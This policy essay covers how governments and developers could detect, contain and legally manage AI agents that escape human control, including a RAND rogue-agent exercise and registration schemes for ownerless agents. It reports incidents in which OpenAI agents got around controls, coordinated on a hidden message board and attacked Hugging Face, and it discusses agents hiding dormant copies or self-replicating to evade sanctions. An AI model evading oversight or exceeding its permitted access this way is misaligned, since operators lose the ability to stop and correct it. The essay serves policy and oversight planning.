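The developer is the first line of defence, because it can usually stop its own agents fastest. OpenAI's internal shutdown procedure includes a 30-minute rule, but a time limit doesn't help if staff think an alarm doesn't justify stopping the agents. OpenAI's on-call responders made that judgment after colleagues found the agents' message board in June 2026.

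A developer that recognises a serious incident may not have to tell the US federal government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law or rule specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. State laws require only some of this reporting.

Federal agencies have begun to describe what companies should do. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still "sketching the problem space" for NIST, the federal standards agency. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed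 actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it.

Unlike H.R. 9917, this definition clearly covers events during testing, so it would include the attack on Hugging Face. The agencies also define near-misses, and the message board in June would probably have counted as at least a near-miss. But an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so if somebody releases an agent with orders to steal, its thefts are not a control incident, however hard the agent is to stop.

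#### Tracing the agent and choosing a response

A 2016 presidential directive known as PPD-41 divides the work after a serious cyber incident. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security, through what is now CISA, helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence. This arrangement suits an AI agent that breaks into computers better than one that moves money without permission or takes over machinery, both of which the October guidance lists as possible control incidents.

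The president and the National Security Council would then have to assemble a response from laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as export controls, search warrants and the Defense Production Act. For a broader response, the Communications Act lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No president has used this power on the internet, and a court might doubt that an AI agent not backed by any country amounts to a threat of war.

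CISA has practised part of the coordination in two tabletop exercises, in which officials and companies talk through an imaginary crisis, and used the second to test a draft playbook, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*. The exercises were largely about sharing information. Agreeing on who may tell a cloud provider to disconnect a paying customer would be harder.

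#### Evidence and restarting

American investigators can require a cloud or communications provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and can extend that by another 90. Until the request arrives, the company may delete logs on its normal schedule. Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence, since switching off a computer erases its working memory. Responders may have to choose between stopping an agent a few minutes sooner and learning where it has put its other copies.

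Under the October guidance, companies should verify and strengthen their containment before agents resume work. The company itself decides, and should let agents start or resume work only when its leadership is satisfied with the results of a risk assessment, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A company can be satisfied too easily, as OpenAI was when it resumed cyber testing the day before its agents reached the public internet.

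### How China divides the work

China's government faces fewer political obstacles to acting, but it also divides the decisions among different authorities. Under rules in force since November 2025, most companies must report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. These deadlines suit a company that has been hacked better than a developer that hasn't noticed its own AI agents are hacking someone else.

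China's internet regulator has also called for behavioural controls, traceable models and safeguards against loss of control. But Lee and Hedlin write that it shares oversight with the industry and science ministries, the state planning commission and others, and that the country has no specialised central body for AI safety.

Some Chinese agencies also lack technical capacity, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the Slovenian version of the essay, published in Delo. Many of the people with the most expertise work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models, inspect its internal logs or force it to change anything. The government has sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

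A Chinese official who wanted to stop a system would therefore probably find the authority more easily than the expertise. The US government is short of both. Its main testing centre, a part of NIST now called CAISI, has an annual budget of $15 million, according to Lee and Hedlin, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, began testing how people with government experience might handle a much worse emergency than any that has happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the same scenario over two months. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

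In the first half, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

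The four groups had 50 members. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had government experience, while the third had eleven analysts and one government staff member.

#### The disagreement over attribution

All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the answer changed what they wanted to do about China. If China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be very hard if the government had just mobilised against China.

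Waiting for proof was difficult. Participants said they would lean toward more aggressive responses if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. They looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, and settled on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

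The week of doubt in the scenario turned out to be realistic, since tracing the July 2026 attack to OpenAI took about as long. The culprit was an American company that could switch its agents off, a more ordinary source than China, terrorists or an AI system loose on the world's networks. Officials in a future attack should probably check that possibility early, since asking the large developers to search their logs is easy and provokes nobody.

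#### What participants asked for

Participants in every group wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could do it. They had no list of the infrastructure most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. They wanted working backups for services such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China set up before the crisis. Some also wanted a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, which they thought might require help from the AI companies.

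Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some members thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

Many participants thought that by the second half it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively, so they put most of their hope in preparation. But RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread everywhere, so the participants' view is weak evidence of what would happen in a real incident. The exercise is better evidence of what experienced people find they lack when they have to decide. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the capabilities participants asked for would work, but they plan further runs in which participants may have some of them.

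### Two plans for loss of control

Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, track computing resources, and protect whistleblowers. It also recommends that developers rehearse how they would raise an alarm, and that governments consider requiring them to report incidents.

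Unlike most of that advice, Gruetzemacher's framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) addresses what to shut down once a system is already outside human control. It deliberately leaves out detection and verification. He defines loss of control more narrowly, as covering only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A response plan is no use if regaining control is impossible, so he wants governments to make such cases less likely by hardening infrastructure beforehand.

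#### Adversarial and accidental cases

Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into two kinds. In an adversarial case, a system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to what the authorities do. In an accidental case, control fails without any system trying to escape, for example because many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, or because people have come to depend on systems they can no longer switch off.

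He thinks accidental cases call for circuit breakers, automatic measures that quickly disconnect systems from each other and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall sharply. For adversarial cases, he favors escalation, in which progressively more senior officials approve harsher steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. He matches both approaches to three classes of severity.

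| Class | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: at most about one data centre affected | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying AI countermeasures | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a human must approve |
| 1: significant limits on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency limits on computing |
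| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

These classes help officials plan, but they don't supply the threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing. Gruetzemacher defines each class by how much disruption an incident merits, so an official must judge how bad the incident is before using the table. He concedes that the lines between classes are unclear.

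Officials may not know which column to use either. In July, OpenAI's agents deliberately got around its controls, which looks adversarial, but hundreds of them also ended up coordinating with one another over a test score, which looks more like an accident. The choice of column mattered little then, because OpenAI could end its own runs and the attack was at most class 0. It would matter more at class 1, because resetting a network quickly is sensible after an accident but dangerous if an adversary is waiting for the reset.

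#### Making sure the system is gone

Gruetzemacher distinguishes between containing a system and neutralising it. A contained system can do no further damage, but it may start again when the authorities restore networks and power. An adversarial system might even leave dormant copies on ordinary devices, set to restart when the restrictions end. He therefore wants officials to remove the threat before they ease any restrictions, and suggests that data centres restart in a limited "safe mode" for checks. If removal stops too early, any remaining copies could also start again.

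His requirements are hardest to meet at class 2. Cutting off power could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so he would require approval at the highest political level and very high confidence that the threat is real. He admits that officials may not reach such confidence quickly. They might have enough evidence only after a shutdown could no longer work. Stockpiling food and medicine would help, because if a country can survive a shutdown, its government can order one on weaker evidence.

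### Last resorts

In the second half of RAND's exercise, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who worked on the exercise, assessed three such options in a separate 2025 paper: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI countermeasures. Gruetzemacher draws on this paper.

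Of the three options, a nuclear explosion high above the earth would do the most collateral harm, and it might not work. The explosion produces a pulse that can damage electrical equipment over a very wide area, but the effect on any particular machine is uncertain. In 1962, an American test above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away, and damaged several satellites, but most of the islands' equipment kept working. A pulse might disable a hospital and leave a well-protected data centre running. Only a nuclear-armed state could use this option, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

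Vermeer considers a complete global internet shutdown particularly difficult. The internet has no central switch, and thousands of separate companies and governments run its networks. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could still help, though the system would probably keep spreading. Even a partial shutdown would interrupt payments, medical services and supply chains. It could also cut off the people trying to coordinate the response. One of RAND's groups had already worried that a rogue agent would compromise ordinary communications.

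The third option would do the least direct damage, but nobody has built it. Vermeer describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and destroy the rogue system, and "digital vermin" that would multiply quickly and use up the computing resources the rogue system needs. He is unsure whether the vermin could compete with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher points out that a hunter/killer would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so the government might end up with two systems it couldn't control. He would use such tools mainly to clean up after containment, because they don't immediately cut a system off from computers or power.

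### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration has put a temporary task force in charge. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on October 4, 2026, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is not among them.

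The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that lasts 120 days, until about February 12, 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees, led by Michael (reporting and response), Kupor (critical infrastructure) and Ferguson (law enforcement and responsibility). The task force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a working group on carrying out the September accord.

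Michael's committee matters most in an emergency because its job includes developing ways for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But they can't easily punish a delay when no federal rule sets a deadline for reporting. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, but either agency would need to show that a company had broken an existing law.

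The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Lee and Hedlin note that it is not a regulator, so its recommendations would need enforceable measures to back them. By early December, the task force had a charter, committees and a study under way, but had not publicly announced a finished reporting system.

The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on November 5. It coordinates the department's AI cases and serves as its contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The memorandum behind it focuses on misuse of AI by people and states, but the task force also gives prosecutors one place to take a case about an AI agent that acted without anyone's instructions, if they can find a law that fits.

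### The US–China incident channel

All four of RAND's groups wanted a back channel to China, and in September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to create one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes announcements in which both governments promise a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported on November 11 that the US-China AI dialogue had begun but that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government is known to have sent a warning through the channel by early December, though either might well keep one secret.

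Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Three days before the meeting, Washington had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected.

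Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government has much information to send, because AI companies don't currently give their governments what a useful warning would need. The recipient would also have to believe the warning. During an attack like the one in RAND's scenario, a Chinese official might call to say that the agents were not China's, but China would also say this if the agents were its own. The channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand on the technical evidence a warning should contain, such as network logs that the other side could compare with its own.

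## Legal status and registration for systems without an owner

Most agents without an owner would never cause an emergency. They would rent servers, sell services and occasionally cause damage, and ordinary property and contract law would limit what they could do. American law doesn't let an AI system own anything, make a contract or sue in its own name, so it needs a person to do these things for it.

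An agent without legal status can't sue, which gives a government some power over it even if no official issues an order. If a host takes the agent's prepaid rent and then switches it off, the agent can't go to court to get the money back, nor can it sue a customer who doesn't pay. Somebody who signs contracts for the agent solves both problems, but that person then owns the money, owes the debts and can receive a stop order.

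An agent that can't legally own money can still control it. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it, and the network that processes the payment doesn't check whether the spender is a legal person. An agent with the only key could pay its hosts in advance for years. It would struggle mainly when it needed an enforceable promise, such as a loan or a long lease.

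It is also not always clear who owns the money. If the agent's owner has died, it probably belongs to the estate. If nobody knows who launched the agent, US state laws on unclaimed property might apply, but they depend on a bank or company handing the property over. A victim could win in court and know which wallet holds the money but still be unable to collect it.

### Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood

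Several US states have made it harder for a court to treat an AI system as a legal person. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of research on these measures, reports that legislators in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 and that four of the bills have passed.

| State | What the measure does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals, objects and "environmental elements" | Law since 2022 |
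| North Dakota | Bars government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | The same, with a longer list of non-persons | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee (SB 837) | Excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" | Governor signed it in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026 |
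| Ohio (HB 469) | Would deny personhood, property and company office | In a House committee in August 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Would deny personhood to 11 categories, including AI | Pending in June 2026 |

The enactment dates before 2026, the Oklahoma vote and the pending bills come from The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Its June listing of Tennessee's bill as pending was out of date. AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports that the bill passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2, and the same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it.

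Idaho's law has two sentences. The first denies personhood to AI "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", according to *Idaho Legislation*, and the second protects companies and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 1, 2022. The Idaho and Utah measures prevent any government entity from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, is challenging Utah's law, arguing that it breaches the separation of powers.

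#### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed of these texts. Under it, an AI system could not own or control property, including bank accounts and digital assets. It could not marry or be a director, officer or manager of a company. Everything it earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. "Any attempt to hold an AI system liable is void", so a victim would have to sue a person.

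The bill tries to make sure that every AI system has an owner. It defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system, and requires owners to supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. A victim could sue a parent company if it had deliberately left an AI subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, or had used the subsidiary to hide who was responsible.

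These rules would help most when an owner is hiding behind a company. If the agent's only known owner had died penniless, or nobody could tell who had launched it, the bill would stop victims from suing the agent and would not give them anyone else to sue. They could still sue the developer, but would generally have to prove negligence or a defect.

The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists House committee hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. The committee had not reported the bill out by late August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The bill will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends in December.

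#### Reasons for and against these laws

Supporters of these bills want to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, presented it this way and said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Ohio's sponsor gave a religious reason, saying that human beings bear God's image and that moral agency comes from this.

Critics in The Regulatory Review and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* mainly object that legislators are settling open questions too soon. The Regulatory Review proposes that each law expire after a set period, such as ten years, unless legislators renew it. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, so the bans do little to make companies more accountable.

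Some of the bills, including Ohio's, also declare that AI is not conscious or sentient, which has little to do with who should pay for damage. A corporation can own property and be sued, though few people think it is conscious. A legislature could therefore give an AI system a narrow legal status, or refuse to, without deciding whether it is conscious.

### Companies with no human members

A person who wanted to get round these laws might try putting the agent inside a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite two law professors, Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki, who argue that software can already control a legal entity. Bayern's method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a common form of American business whose owners are called members:

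1. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC's operating agreement requires it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and some money to the LLC.
4. The founder resigns, leaving a company with no members that can still own property and make contracts.

The last step is legally doubtful. Delaware, for example, generally dissolves an LLC with no members unless somebody joins it or the last member's representative agrees to continue it. Bayern argues that some states let the operating agreement override such rules. The founder could also set up two LLCs that own each other, so that each has a member but neither has a human member. A judge might well reject either arrangement, since legislators plainly expected companies to have people behind them.

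Idaho's law wouldn't clearly prevent a founder from forming a company directed by software, because the company would be the legal person, not the software. Ohio's bill would come closer, because it would bar the software from being a manager or controlling property. But the founder could appoint a human manager who had promised to follow the software's decisions, or form the company in another state, whose law would normally govern its internal affairs.

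Officials might not notice a company that no living person owns. Many states don't ask who owns an LLC, and since March 2025 the federal government has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Wyoming and Tennessee also have statutes for organisations that people run partly through an algorithm. Governments could require every company to name a living person who ultimately owns it, and could dissolve any company that can't. This would be a more direct remedy than denying personhood to AI.

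### Suing an agent like a ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by four Google DeepMind researchers, proposes the opposite of Ohio's bill. It treats legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a government can separate, so an agent could be sued without having a right to vote or to humane treatment.

Maritime law offers one model for dealing with AI systems that have no owner. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so a claimant can sue the ship itself. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if nobody pays, sell it to satisfy the judgment. In the same way, a court could seize an ownerless agent's money and "arrest" its core software.

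An AI agent without an owner would first have to register. Registration would give it a title, or right to do business, and other companies would refuse to deal with an agent that had none. A court could take away the agent's title along with its money. Agents might also need a minimum amount of capital or insurance to register.

Leibo and colleagues considered requiring every agent to have an owner, who has rights over it, or a guardian, who would manage its affairs for its benefit. They rejected both as insufficient because the person can die, disappear or hide, and they expect this to happen often. That is a fair criticism of an owner requirement, but the agent can hide too, and a court can't seize software it can't find or take its bitcoin without the key.

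Unlike a ship, an agent under judgment could also copy itself and start again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business. They suggest two ways to prevent it. In one, each agent has a permanent, non-transferable identifier and deposits money, which it forfeits for bad conduct. In the other, an agent can do business only as part of a network of supervisors and colleagues. If the agent causes harm, its supervisors also face sanctions, though milder ones, and its copies inherit its bad reputation.

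Legal status and registration both depend on the companies that train the underlying models to check an agent's registration before letting it use a model. An agent with its own copy of openly published weights could avoid this check.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want every capable agent to act through an algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

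A human owner would give an AI manager the A-corp's secret key, and the manager could issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to read network settings or to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the A-corp's owners and the matching public keys, so a bank could check in a fraction of a second whether an instruction was genuine. The A-corp would be responsible for everything its systems did with a valid permission, and could not argue that one of them had exceeded its role.

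This is meant to solve two problems. One is connecting each action to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. The other, "thick" identity, is finding a lasting unit that courts can punish when thousands of short-lived copies share the work. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become such units without anyone having to count the copies, because an AI manager that gave the key to a system with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's money, and careless A-corps would go bankrupt. This assumes the managers act to protect resources they need.

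An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Arbel and colleagues think this limit would encourage people to register, and they note that courts can make owners pay more if they underfunded the company for its risks or used it to hide fraud. They are open to unlimited liability if these rules prove inadequate. But without a minimum capital requirement, an owner could put $1,000 into an A-corp and let it risk causing many millions of dollars in losses.

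They don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, and a money launderer would prefer not to check. Eventually they would require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. They might also make a business that didn't check share liability for the harm.

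Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report that Argentina's congress is considering a proposal by President Javier Milei for AI-run companies, and that Delaware introduced a proposal in July for an "Artificial Intelligence Company". They doubt that agents need legal personhood, because existing law can already hold people and companies responsible and an owner might use an agent's personhood to avoid liability. If Delaware does create such companies, Idaho's courts may have to decide whether one is a company that uses AI or, in effect, an AI system with legal personhood.

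### AULA and expiring credentials

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes that AI systems remain property. Under its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry would record each system as a "legal object" belonging to one or more identified people or companies, and would refuse to register any system whose ownership was unclear.

Each system would carry machine-readable contracts and legal rules, and software would check them every time the system tried to act. Someone could revoke the system's authority, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch". If the system became detached from the person responsible for it, its credentials would expire.

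Expiry is useful because it works even if nobody notices that an owner has died. An agent that pays its bills on time gives its host no reason to ask questions, but it would still lose its credentials when no one renewed them. The disadvantage is that the agent might be doing something important at the time. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute, and that continues to do so after its owner's death. Its users could suffer if it suddenly stopped because no one had renewed its credentials.

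An agent with expired credentials could also keep dealing with anyone who didn't check them. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and warn that unregistered agents that can copy themselves could cause broad economic instability. They cite research Anthropic published in October, *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*. If models can do this, agents would have more places to run where nobody checks their credentials.

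AULA would give plaintiffs someone to sue over a registered system. That matters because lawyers do sue owners they can find. According to the paper, California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the attack on Hugging Face and other alleged cyberattacks, claiming the company had tested its models without adequate safeguards.

### Ball's identifiers for lawful and criminal agents

Ball would let an agent have no owner as long as it obeyed the law. Every agent would have a permanent identifier, like a Social Security number, that was usually linked to a human user. An agent with no human behind it would have an identifier marking it as such. It could keep trading unless it committed crimes, in which case officials would blacklist it and freeze its assets.

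He would still restrict what ownerless agents could do in the physical world. They might not be able to buy real estate, and only an agent with a responsible human could operate something like a bulldozer.

It is unclear what the identifier should attach to. If each running agent had its own, a blacklisted agent could try to start again as a copy. Ball also considers attaching the identifier to the underlying model, so that crimes by some ownerless agents would shut out every ownerless agent that used the same model. He thinks this would give AI systems that help to build new models a reason to make those models law-abiding. But it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong, and anyone could get a rival's agents banned by committing crimes with the same model.

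Ball offers this as the outline of an institution that nobody has built, and doubts that the US government could build it alone.

### A dead owner and $500,000 of damage

Suppose an agent sells translations and keeps $200,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet. Its owner dies, leaving no other property, and nobody tells the agent's host. Months later, the agent breaks into a customer's computers and destroys records, costing the customer $500,000. There is no insurance, and nobody else is at fault.

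| Approach | Who pays | Who controls the agent afterwards | What the customer is still owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present law | The estate, if someone can open the wallet | In law, whoever administers the estate; in practice, perhaps nobody | $300,000, or $500,000 if the wallet stays shut |
| Leibo and colleagues | The agent, from its money and the sale of its business | The court, then a buyer; nobody if the court cancels the title | $300,000, less the sale price |
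| Algorithmic corporation | The A-corp, from its own assets | Its AI managers, with the heirs as owners, until the money runs out | $300,000 |
| AULA | The estate | A new registered owner; if there is none, the agent's credentials expire | $300,000 |
| Ball | Nobody at first; officials freeze the $200,000 | The agent itself, cut off from lawful business | $500,000, or $300,000 if a court awards the frozen money to the customer |

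Under any of these approaches, the customer can normally recover at most 40 percent of the loss, because the agent has no more money. The approaches differ mostly in how likely the customer is to get that much. Under Leibo's approach, the customer might do slightly better if someone wanted to buy the agent's business. A sale for $50,000 would still leave $250,000 unpaid. But a buyer would worry that the agent had kept a copy of itself, and so might not offer much.

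Under the A-corp approach, the shares would pass to the owner's heirs when an owner died. If there were no heirs, they would go to the US state, as unclaimed estates generally do, so the company would never be entirely ownerless. The heirs might have trouble controlling the company because an AI manager would have the secret key, so the registry would need a procedure for giving them a new one. A court could find that the owner had put too little money into the company, but a claim against an empty estate would be worthless.

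Under AULA, a regulator would do better to freeze the agent's money before its credentials expire. If the credentials expired first, the agent might no longer be able to pay through an ordinary bank, and the money could be stuck in the wallet. In this case, the credentials might also have expired before the agent broke into anything. If expiry had stopped the agent, that would have been better for the customer than any lawsuit.

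Ball's proposal targets crime, and freezing an agent's money doesn't compensate the victim. If the agent had destroyed the records by accident, it might not count as criminal and could keep its $200,000 and its customers. Ball's system would also need a rule for lawsuits, perhaps the one Leibo and colleagues suggest.

All four could pay the customer in full if the agent needed $500,000 of insurance to register. An insurer would also want to know who was supervising the agent, and would probably cancel the policy or raise the price when it learned that nobody was.

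Only AULA fits easily with the personhood laws. Ohio's bill would forbid suing the agent itself or letting AI manage an A-corp. Ohio officials could issue Ball's identifiers, but an ownerless agent with one still couldn't own its earnings or make a binding contract.

### Whether a total ban would push agents into crime

Ball argues against banning all ownerless agents on the grounds that those shut out of lawful work would turn to crime. To see when this would happen, suppose running an agent costs $200 a week, and three agents could each earn $260 a week lawfully. They differ in how much they could expect to make from crime after losses to the authorities. Each chooses whatever pays best, and shuts down if it can't cover its costs.

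| Weekly income from crime | If lawful work is open to it | Under a total ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $150 | Works lawfully | Shuts down |
| $230 | Works lawfully | Turns to crime |
| $400 | Commits crime | Commits crime |

Banning ownerless AI systems from working turns a system to crime only if crime pays more than the system's costs but less than lawful work. If crime wouldn't cover most systems' costs, a ban mainly reduces their number. If crime pays most systems more than lawful work, letting them work lawfully does little good.

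Ball's own forecasts make the middle case less common. He suspects that competition would push lawful pay down to near subsistence. If it fell to $205 a week, for example, an agent that could make $230 from crime would turn to crime with or without a ban. Only an agent that could make between $200 and $205 from crime would still behave as he predicts. An agent earning $5 a week above its costs would also have little future income to lose if officials blacklisted it, although it might have savings.

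His argument is stronger if some lawful work pays well, and he says he is very unsure how the market will develop. It also depends on agents being willing to do anything to keep earning. An agent strongly disposed to obey the law might stop earning.

His comparison with the drug trade has another weakness. Drug bans fail partly because people want the drugs and have no legal way to buy them. A ban on ownerless agents would be more like a ban on unregistered cars, because someone who wants cheap translation could still hire an agent that has an owner.

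A ban would also be simpler to apply, because a host would only have to check whether an agent had a responsible owner, not judge whether it was honest. Under Ball's approach, officials can freeze an agent's assets only after it has done something wrong, and by then it may have grown rich or copied itself many times. And if ownerless agents can trade lawfully, an owner who fears a lawsuit can more easily abandon a profitable agent.

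However, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that strict limits on agents' access to payment systems could drive them to cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight. A ban would also shut down useful agents whose owners had died.

A government could deal with much of this by banning ownerless operation but giving an orphaned agent time to find a new owner. A customer, a charity or a public trustee could take it on, and its money would stay frozen until then. This would preserve the best part of Ball's argument, that an agent should have some lawful way to continue. It would do nothing about agents that somebody deliberately released to avoid control, but those would be unlikely to register under his system either.

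### The cost to privacy and anonymity

Both a ban and Ball's more permissive system require a way to tell which agents have owners. The simplest way is a public list connecting every agent to a person, but this would expose a great deal about users. People already let agents read their email, book medical appointments and do their shopping, so a record of everything an agent did could reveal most of its user's life.

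Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu describe a less intrusive method, which came out of a workshop they held in August. An agent would show different pseudonyms to different businesses, and each pseudonym would work like a car's number plate. A business could confirm that somebody was responsible for the agent without learning who. A registry or other neutral party would hold the name and disclose it only through a legal process after the agent caused harm. Businesses could skip identity checks for small purchases but ask for more identification before letting an agent open a bank account or rent AI chips.

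Pseudonymous registration would protect people's privacy from shopkeepers better than from governments. Whoever held the registered names could match them to the pseudonyms, so a hacker or an official with a broad enough order could reconstruct what a person's agents had done. Using several registries would limit the damage from any one leak, but investigators would have more of them to ask.

Arbel and colleagues say their registry would put no new burden on people who act for themselves. That is hard to believe, because an agent could avoid registration by pretending to be a human customer, and a business legally required to catch it would have to ask customers to prove they were people. Hadfield and colleagues accept that this would cause friction. Ball's system would go further by giving human users unique identifiers, though he would still allow anonymous speech.

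Leibo and colleagues worry that poor people might sell their proof-of-humanity credentials to AI systems that wanted to escape sanctions. Making the credentials non-transferable would help, but it couldn't stop someone from logging in and letting an agent take over.

Checks would pose less risk to privacy if they applied only where an agent could do serious harm. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their rule, limited to fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. It should also cover renting large amounts of computing power. Agents that post comments or buy books could then remain anonymous, but so could agents used for small-scale fraud.

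## Threats and offers made to the system itself

Most of a government's tools target the people and companies around an AI system. A government could also try to influence the system directly, by threatening to shut it down if it leaves its owner or by offering it something if it stays. Ball's plan in Hyperdimensional to blacklist criminal agents already relies partly on this approach, because it assumes agents would obey the law to keep trading.

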